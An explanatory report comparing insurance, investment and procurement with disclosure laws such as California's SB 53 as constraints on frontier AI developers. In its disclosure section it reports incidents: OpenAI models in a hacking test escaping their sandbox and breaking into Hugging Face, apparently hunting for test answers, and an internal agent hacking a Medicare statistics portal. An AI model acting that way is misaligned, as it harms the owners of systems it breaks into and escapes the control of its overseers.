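# Insurers, investors and procurement officers as constraints on AI developers

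## What power do insurers, investors and procurement officers have over an AI developer?

Insurers, investors and procurement officers have power over an AI developer because each can withhold something the developer wants. Insurers sell cover against losses, investors provide capital, and procurement officers, who buy goods and services for governments or large organisations, sign contracts that bring in revenue. Since about 2020, writers on AI policy have proposed using such commercial dealings to push frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to take more care. The usual alternative is a disclosure regime, which requires companies to publish or report information but does not require a given level of safety.

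### Tail risk and liability insurance

Tail risk is the risk of an event that is unlikely in any year but would cause very large losses. In 2010 a well that BP was drilling from the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, according to *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), and its market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. If the chance of such an accident had been one in a thousand a year, the clean-up and settlement costs would have averaged $65 million a year, which a company of BP's size could overlook for decades.

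Liability insurance covers money that a company owes to other people for harm it has caused. The company pays the insurer a premium, usually every year, and the insurer pays damages up to a limit. If the limit is $100 million and a court awards $300 million, the company still owes $200 million. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover, so a company whose policy excludes AI-related harm pays for all such harm itself. Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, against their largest losses. When reinsurers will not take on a risk, ordinary insurers have less capacity for it, meaning the total amount they are able and willing to cover.

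### Insurers

In a disaster, an insurer loses whatever it has promised to pay, minus what its reinsurers contribute. Before offering cover, it assesses the customer in a process called underwriting. It can then charge a risky developer more, require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, or refuse to insure the developer.

Higher prices change behaviour, though some of the change has little to do with safety. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial property in the United States who faced rising premiums in places prone to natural disasters. Some installed new roofs, which made damage less likely. Others lowered their premiums without improving the building by accepting higher deductibles, the part of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything.

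An insurer's conditions work best when the customer needs the policy to sell something. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe small AI vendors whose large corporate customers want financial protection before they sign. The vendors buy insurance to provide it, and the insurer requires safeguards before selling them a policy. All three writers have a commercial interest in this argument, since Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards, audits and risk models for this market, and Trout is a consultant to it. They concede that insurers still lack sophisticated risk models for frontier systems. Their example also concerns small firms selling narrow products, and a frontier developer differs from them in what could go wrong and in how much it needs insurance.

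Refusing cover seems to be an insurer's strongest power, but it can end insurers' influence if they all use it. An insurer that refuses a careless developer and covers its careful rival gives both a reason to be careful. If every insurer excludes AI risk for every developer, no insurer loses money in a disaster, and none has a reason to inspect anybody. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in July that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. By September, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was describing a general withdrawal in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

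### Investors

Shareholders can lose everything they put in, but they do not owe the company's debts beyond that. Investors can pay less for shares in a company that looks dangerous, ask for control rights such as votes or board seats, or decline to invest. The investigation they carry out beforehand, called due diligence, covers the company's prospects as well as its risks, so Tomei and colleagues call it both a carrot and a stick.

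They offer BP as evidence that investors can force a company to reform. BP's shareholders pressed it to disclose its liabilities, and it changed its safety practices, but they did so after the blowout, when they had already lost money. The case is therefore weak evidence that investors would have demanded better precautions beforehand.

The same authors write the value of an investment to a cautious investor as

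RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV stands for risk-adjusted value. E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible returns spread around that average, and λ is a number for how much the investor dislikes the spread. Take a stake that will be worth $100 unless a disaster, with a chance of one in a thousand, wipes it out. The average is $99.90 and the standard deviation is about $3.16. With λ set at 0.5, the investor values the stake at about $98.32, so a small chance of total ruin takes less than 2% off the price. The answer would be the same if the disaster also cost strangers a trillion dollars, because the shareholders would not have to pay them. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody deliberately adds it in. They also argue that poor information can push λ in either direction,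 making some investors warier than they need to be and others, especially in a boom, too bold.

The stock market listing of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how little power ordinary shareholders may have over an AI developer. Its prospectus, filed in October 2026, contained more than 90 pages of risk factors, including a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Anthropic nonetheless priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). That price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares rose on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

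The buyers did not get much control either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, a company that the founders organised holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. In elections for the remaining directors, the public shareholders could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together.

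Investors may have considered the danger, but a share price combines all of a company's prospects, so nobody can tell from $83 how much buyers deducted for a catastrophe. Only insurers and investors in instruments such as catastrophe bonds price tail risk directly. Buyers of a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens, and they demand extra interest for taking that chance, so the extra interest is in effect a price for the risk. Tomei and colleagues suggest that AI incidents affecting a whole society might lead to a market in such bonds.

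### Procurement officers

A large customer gives a developer revenue and, often, a reputation that helps it sell to others. If the product fails badly, it may interrupt or damage the customer's operations and expose the customer to public blame. The customer's procurement officer can write safety terms into the contract, audit the supplier, or buy elsewhere.

These powers are stronger when the order is larger. Tomei and colleagues point to the US military, whose annual budget of $916 billion exceeds the total spending of most countries, and whose suppliers accept detailed security and reporting rules to get a share of it. On the civilian side, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, brought an AI contract clause into force on October 19, 2026. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) highlights three rights that the clause combines: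 notice when the supplier changes a model, access to the replacement, and tests that the buyer runs itself. A buyer with those rights can find out how a new model behaves before relying on it. Zava recommends the same structure to private companies, but warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. Even GSA's final wording includes changes that industry groups had asked for, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

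Procurement officers mostly set conditions and pass losses back to the seller; they seldom price the risk of disaster. They pass losses back through indemnities, in which the seller agrees to pay if its product causes the buyer certain losses. Trout and colleagues report that Microsoft offered to cover its customers against copyright claims over its AI tools in late 2023, and that within months OpenAI, Adobe and others were doing the same. Anthropic has even given indemnities with no cap on the amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

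An indemnity keeps the loss with the company best placed to prevent it, which is useful as long as that company can pay, but it also gives the buyer less reason to check the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI-related risks. Procurement officers who cannot price the risk of a catastrophe themselves could then insist that the seller find an insurer to do it.

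### Where the idea comes from

The proposal that private organisations should do some of the regulation of AI comes mainly from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad legal requirements into technical ones fast enough. Industry bodies have the technical skill, they say, but their standards involve choices about values, and voters cannot hold them to account for those choices.

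Under their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve them, and requires AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. Companies can switch between regulators, which compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator that misses the government's targets risks losing its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing by being lenient. The earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), also by Clark and Hadfield, distinguishes this from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, decides what regulation must achieve.

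Hadfield and Clark consider a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. In their example, the government first announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. It then appoints experts to decide which companies get a licence. A company might qualify if its work justifies high confidence that a determined attacker could not get meaningful help from the model in producing certain toxins. The experts would start with that general principle and add more specific requirements, perhaps numerical ones, as they learned from the licensed companies' results.

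A private regulator of this kind could lose its licence, but if a model it had approved helped someone make a toxin, it would not have to compensate the victims unless lawmakers added a rule requiring it. Hadfield and Clark's proposal therefore provides private checking for public goals, but the money at risk has to come from another source.

Tomei and colleagues address these institutions more directly. They group together insurance, which spreads risk; auditing, which uncovers information; procurement standards, which set common requirements; and investor due diligence, which steers capital. Regulatory markets are, in their view, one structure in which these mechanisms could operate. They call standardised disclosure the foundation of all four, not something the mechanisms replace, because insurers, buyers and investors need comparable information. They also say that market forces alone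 may not protect society. Their supporting cases are commercial property, the video-call company Zoom, NASA's Apollo programme and BP. In each, firms changed their conduct under commercial pressure or contract rules. None of the cases involves a frontier AI developer or has a comparison group to show what the firms would have done anyway.

### The claim

The stronger claim to test is that institutions that stand to lose money from a rare AI disaster can hold frontier developers to safety standards more firmly than disclosure rules can. The claim applies only when someone is liable for the loss, someone can check the precautions, and the developer needs what the institution is withholding.

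A liability insurer covers only losses that a court or settlement makes its customer pay. For example, Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover. That case had identifiable claimants, a body of law they could use and a sum they would accept. It may be much harder to make anyone pay for harm that reaches millions of people through a chain of several companies.

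An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one has to charge them the same. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine non-public information and report conclusions that insurers and investors can rely on. They argue that publication is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Without such audits or something similar, insurers and buyers have to take a developer's word that it is meeting the safety conditions in a policy or purchase contract.

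The need for insurance is the easiest of the three to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale, enough to pay the copyright settlement 87 times or a bill the size of BP's twice. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company told investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents. Anthropic added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It still sold its models and its shares despite this gap in cover. But it does need capital, since Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing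 power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Such a developer can do without an insurer far more easily than without investors and customers, yet ordinary shareholders and customers don't price the risk of a disaster separately.

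## What do disclosure rules require of AI developers, and what do they leave out?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and report certain incidents to the authorities. The EU law also directly requires developers to assess and reduce those risks, while the two American laws mostly hold developers to commitments they write themselves.

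### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its most demanding requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to lower that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. For models it uses only internally, it must send a confidential summary of the risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

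SB 53 goes beyond disclosure in one respect, by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. But the law sets no minimum for what developers promise in them. A developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Company lawyers also have a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones.

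The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. If a developer lost control of a model and it destroyed $900 million of property without injuring or deceiving anyone, the developer would not have to report it.

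Only California's Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53, and the fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The legislature also narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

Supporters of California's SB 53 see its limited requirements as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves developers room to experiment and lets lawmakers build rules around demonstrated risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems by collecting evidence first, but says that California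 still needs to become better at evaluating models and getting enough information about serious incidents.

Critics doubt that the state can check what developers tell it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

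### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that the act, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, much less time than SB 53 allows, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that also regulates New York's insurers, will oversee developers and can write further rules.

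New York's legislature also cut the fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million, and $3 million for each later one, down from $30 million. The Act gives victims no right to sue over a violation.

Other legislatures may soon change the rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California lawmakers introduced bills in December that include independent oversight of frontier developers. A draft federal bill would override state laws on model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

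### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, although the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Some of these duties only require disclosure. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) sets out. Providers of the most advanced models must also take measures against risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Article 55 of the Act requires them to test these models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, secure them, and report serious incidents.

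A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Developers who follow its safety chapter write a framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The chapter also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, ranging from two days when a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The EU rules also leave a good deal to the company's judgement, because developers choose their own thresholds for acceptable risk, but here an official can challenge the choice.

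The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

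| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
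| Duty to reduce risk | Follow own framework | Follow own framework | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |

### The fines compared with a developer's income

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.006% of that, or roughly what the company took in every 16 minutes. The expected cost is lower, because the Attorney General has to discover the violation and win the case. If that happened one time in ten, the average cost of a violation would be at most $100,000. A developer with several violations could owe several fines, and it might lose customers if it were found to have misled the public, but the fine alone is too small to influence when it releases a model.

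The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be about $978 million for Anthropic if its revenue in the second half of the year only matched the first half's. That is nearly a thousand times the Californian figure. Few companies would ignore a fine that large, but the AI Office still has to find the violation with a small staff.

### How well developers disclose

Developers tell the public less than they could. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of a Stanford-led project, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, though new companies and questions in the index, rather than greater secrecy, may explain some of the fall. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can answer most of the questions if it wants to. Companies were least open about their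 training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

It is harder to check whether developers follow their published frameworks, because outsiders usually see only the frameworks themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 would not prevent such a change if the developer published it with a justification. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

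The hearing where Bauer-Kahan spoke was about an incident that SB 53's reporting rules had not covered. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models seem to have been looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. An official at the Office of Emergency Services said at the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

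KQED attributes this partly to an exemption for safety evaluations, but the text of the law exempts only deception that a test was designed to provoke. The requirement of death, injury or catastrophic damage excludes far more. In Europe, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to 高.

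OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities in May, well before that period began. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. An insurer or a court would want to know both, but a developer that discloses voluntarily can leave them out.

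### The Medicare portal breach

Another OpenAI case shows how long a government can wait to learn of an incident on its own systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

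OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message the next day. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The government was also responsible for some of the delay, because the Prime Minister's office heard nothing until nine days after the email arrived.

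A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach, but it could have shortened the wait after that. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York's law gives them 72 hours. Had these deadlines applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27 under California's law or August 15 under New York's, instead of September 10. SB 53 would probably not have required a report anyway, because nobody was hurt.

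Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). An official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of the first disclosure inadequate. It recommended that Australia consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases where a model misbehaves without attacking anything. The government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

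OpenAI attracted this criticism because it searched its records and reported what it found, though late. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report, so rules that punish late reports without requiring developers to look for incidents could reward those that don't look.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

The best-known general attack on disclosure rules is *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They argue that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and recipients read it, understand it and use it to make better decisions. They think this rarely happens, because most people do not want to study mortgage terms or medical consent forms, and each new form leaves them less attention for the others. Lawmakers keep requiring more disclosure anyway because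 it costs the government little and offends few people.

Much of this criticism concerns ordinary consumers, but the main readers of a frontier developer's safety framework are journalists, rival companies, officials and insurers, who have more time and expertise. The bigger problem with AI disclosure is probably the company, which chooses the tests, describes the results and knows far more than any reader.

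The Toxics Release Inventory is the usual example of disclosure that worked. A 1986 US law, passed after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, required factories to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The law did not require them to release less, but reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade, as newspapers and local campaigners used the figures to name the worst polluters.

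The true size of that fall is less certain, because the companies estimated their own releases. Other environmental rules also tightened over the same years, which may explain part of it. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), by Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that companies had reported. AI disclosures are also self-reported, and there is no equivalent of those monitors to check them against.

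The evidence from restaurants has changed even more. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was among the strongest evidence for disclosure.

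Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the admissions with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), and the 20% fall did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other southern Californian counties showed the same apparent improvement without changing their grading.

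Government inspectors graded restaurants on a common scale, and customers could read the result at the door. Safety frameworks have none of these advantages. If even restaurant grades have a doubtful health benefit, it would be rash to expect much from documents that developers write about themselves. Toxic release reporting is a more hopeful precedent because it gave campaigners a number to compare across factories and years. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act produces such a number for AI.

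### Disclosure as evidence for insurers and courts

Disclosure can still matter if someone else uses it to set a price or prove a case. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, bases this argument on cyber insurance. After a breach, some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because a written account might later prove negligence. This protected the insurer from claims but kept the customer from learning what had gone wrong. According to Trout, laws requiring companies to notify people of breaches made incidents harder to hide, and insurers and their customers put more effort into preventing harm. Trout has a commercial interest in AI insurance but concedes that insurance alone can give companies bad incentives.

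An insurer needs more than a list of incidents to price the risk. To estimate how often agents break into other people's systems, it has to divide the number of break-ins by the number of runs in which one could have happened. The Medicare case provides one break-in and a vague "billions" of runs. The insurer would also need to know how hard each developer had looked for incidents, since a company that reports none may be careful or may not have checked.

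In a negligence lawsuit, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A published framework helps by recording what the company itself thought necessary, and an incident report can show what the company knew and when. Tomei and colleagues similarly see disclosure as support for other constraints on developers, and treat common disclosure standards as the foundation for market pressure.

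SB 53 gives insurers less evidence than it could. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymised totals. Those totals may help an insurer judge the industry as a whole, but the insurer cannot use them to tell which developer deserves a lower premium. For that, it would have to require developers to hand over their incident records as a condition of cover.

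## How does putting a price on a rare disaster change what a developer does?

A price on a rare disaster gives a developer a reason to prevent it now, because a safer developer should pay a lower premium every year, whether or not the disaster ever happens. How strong that reason is depends mostly on how much the insurer has promised to pay and how well it can tell careful developers from careless ones. Economists developed this theory with motorists, hazardous waste and nuclear power plants in mind.

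### The judgment-proof problem

A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent that harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how it behaves. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the yearly chance of a disaster given that spending, L the harm, and W the assets that a court can reach. The company chooses x to minimise

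x + p(x) · min(L, W)

where min(L, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. Society would want it to minimise

x + p(x) · L

because somebody bears the whole harm, even if the company does not.

A company that considers only its own costs keeps spending on precautions until another dollar spent saves it only a dollar in expected payments. If its assets are a fifth of the harm, that next dollar would still prevent about five dollars of expected harm, but most of the saving would go to other people.

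The same gap leads companies into activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The company might build it simply because it cannot lose more than the $100 million.

A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for will also not want much insurance. If someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, 70% of their premium for full cover would pay for damages they could not have paid themselves. This is why many economists who see insurance as a safety tool discuss making it compulsory.

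### A worked example

Suppose a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a safety measure costing $150 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The developer would be liable for the harm but has only $20 billion. The measure's yearly value to anyone is 0.5% of what they stand to lose.

| | Stands to lose | Value of the measure per year |
|---|---|---|
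| Society | $100 billion | $500 million |
| Developer | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Insurer with a $10 billion limit | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Insurer with a $500 million limit | $500 million | $2.5 million |

The measure's value to society is more than three times its cost, yet the developer saves money by leaving it out. The insurer with the $500 million limit has even less reason to care, because it loses the same amount whether the harm is $1 billion or $100 billion.

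The incentive an insurer gives a policyholder to reduce risk grows in proportion to the policy's limit. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a person who has $100,000 and could reduce the risk of a much larger harm by 0.1 percentage points. Without insurance, the reduction is worth $100 to that person. A $500,000 policy priced according to the risk adds an incentive of $500.

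If the harm exceeds the developer's and insurer's combined stakes, those stakes add up in the same way. The measure in the example pays for itself once the two have $30 billion at stake between them. For a developer with $20 billion at stake to break even on the measure, it would need a policy of at least $10 billion, and the insurer would have to lower the premium by its whole expected saving.

A richer developer could cover $30 billion without insurance. Anthropic, which had about $131 billion on hand before its share sale, would adopt this measure if it expected to pay for the harm in full. But if the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the measure would be worth $5 billion a year to society and only about $655 million a year to a company that could lose at most $131 billion. The company would still not buy precautions that cost between $655 million and $5 billion a year.

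These sums assume that the developer pays whether or not it was careless. If courts excused any developer that used the measure, leaving it out would cost the developer an expected $200 million a year (1% of $20 billion), while using it would cost $150 million and remove the liability, so the developer would use it. Shavell's 1986 paper shows that a negligence rule of this kind gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful, but his model assumes that courts know what proper care is, which is doubtful for a technology this new.

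### What makes up a premium

An insurer has to charge more than its expected loss. If the developer with the $500 million policy has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would use up the whole limit, the expected loss is $5 million a year. Staff, brokers' commissions and inspections might add $2 million.

The insurer must also be able to pay $500 million if the disaster happens tomorrow, long before it has collected that much in premiums. Suppose it keeps $460 million of its shareholders' money in reserve, and the shareholders want to earn 6 percentage points more than the reserve's safe investments pay. That extra return costs about $28 million a year. The 1% is also only an estimate, so a cautious insurer could add another $5 million in case the true chance is 2%.

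The total is $40 million, or 8% of the limit. The expected loss makes up only an eighth of it, while the costs of capital and uncertainty account for $33 million. The inputs are invented, but the result is close to what insurers have said they would charge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports from conversations with insurers that up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%.

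Ordinary insurance is cheaper because separate losses average out. If 50,000 motorists each have a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim, the combined limits are again $500 million and the expected loss is again $5 million. But if the accidents are unrelated, total claims will almost always fall between $4.3 million and $5.7 million, so the insurer needs less than $1 million in reserve for a bad year. A large insurer can also use the same capital to back an AI policy and, say, hurricane cover, since the two disasters are unlikely to coincide, which would reduce the $28 million. It gains much less by insuring several AI developers whose models might fail for the same reason.

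Most of a tail-risk premium therefore depends little on how careful the customer is. If the developer adopts the $150 million safety measure, the expected loss falls by $2.5 million and the charge for uncertainty might fall by about as much. The capital charge hardly changes, because the insurer still needs enough money to pay $500 million. The total discount might therefore be about $5 million, which is too small to persuade the developer to spend $150 million.

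The insurer could instead make the measure a condition of cover, but it would then risk losing a $40 million premium to a less demanding rival to save $2.5 million a year. That would be worthwhile only if the policy limit were much larger or the developer couldn't get cover elsewhere. The insurer may find it easier to reward evidence about risk than the safety measure itself, because a developer that shows the chance of a disaster is 1% and could not be 2% removes the reason for the uncertainty charge.

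### Capital rules and very rare losses

Regulators set the minimum capital that insurers must hold. The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to have enough to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, which means withstanding a loss that should be exceeded only once in 200 years. Trout sees such rules as one reason why insurers take rare disasters more seriously than other companies do.

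A rule of this kind can still overlook even rarer losses. An insurer might have only one policy, with a $500 million limit and a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying out each year. It would pay nothing in 99.9% of years, so it would meet a 99.5% standard without holding any capital against the policy.

If the insurer sells ten such policies against unrelated disasters, the chance of at least one payout rises to about 1%, and the rule requires it to hold enough for one. If a single flaw in a widely used model would trigger all ten, the chance stays at one in a thousand, and the rule doesn't require the insurer to hold anything, although it could lose $5 billion. Real insurers have many other risks on their books, and Trout notes that regulators and rating agencies also stress-test them. But those tests can only include an AI disaster that someone has thought of.

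### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell's 1986 paper describes a utility worth $200 million that must by law buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If more frequent inspections or better staff training would not lower its premium, the utility may not pay for them. Without the policy, it might have paid for both to protect its own $200 million.

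In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes no care if its premium doesn't depend on its conduct. This is an extreme case, because real companies also have reputations, staff and licences to protect, but insurance priced this way clearly pushes them towards taking less care.

The effect of insurance on a developer's incentives depends on the size of the accident. If a developer with $20 billion and a $500 million policy causes $400 million of harm, the insurer pays everything and the developer loses nothing directly. If the developer causes $100 billion of harm, it loses its $20 billion with or without the policy. Insurance therefore barely changes its incentive to prevent the larger disaster, although paying the premium leaves it with slightly less to lose. Shavell's 2005 paper calls this premium-related moral hazard. In his example, someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium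 has only $170,000 left at stake.

Insurers can limit moral hazard by pricing according to risk, requiring safeguards and refusing cover. They can also monitor the customer during the policy and reject a claim if the required safeguards were missing. A deductible helps too. If it were $100 million, the developer in the example would pay a quarter of a $400 million loss.

All of these except the deductible require the insurer to know what its customer is doing. Shavell observes that insurers can more easily check whether a company has installed a safety device than how its people behave. Similarly, an insurer could confirm that an AI developer restricts access to its model weights, but it would struggle to judge whether a team had taken a worrying test result seriously.

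### Adverse selection

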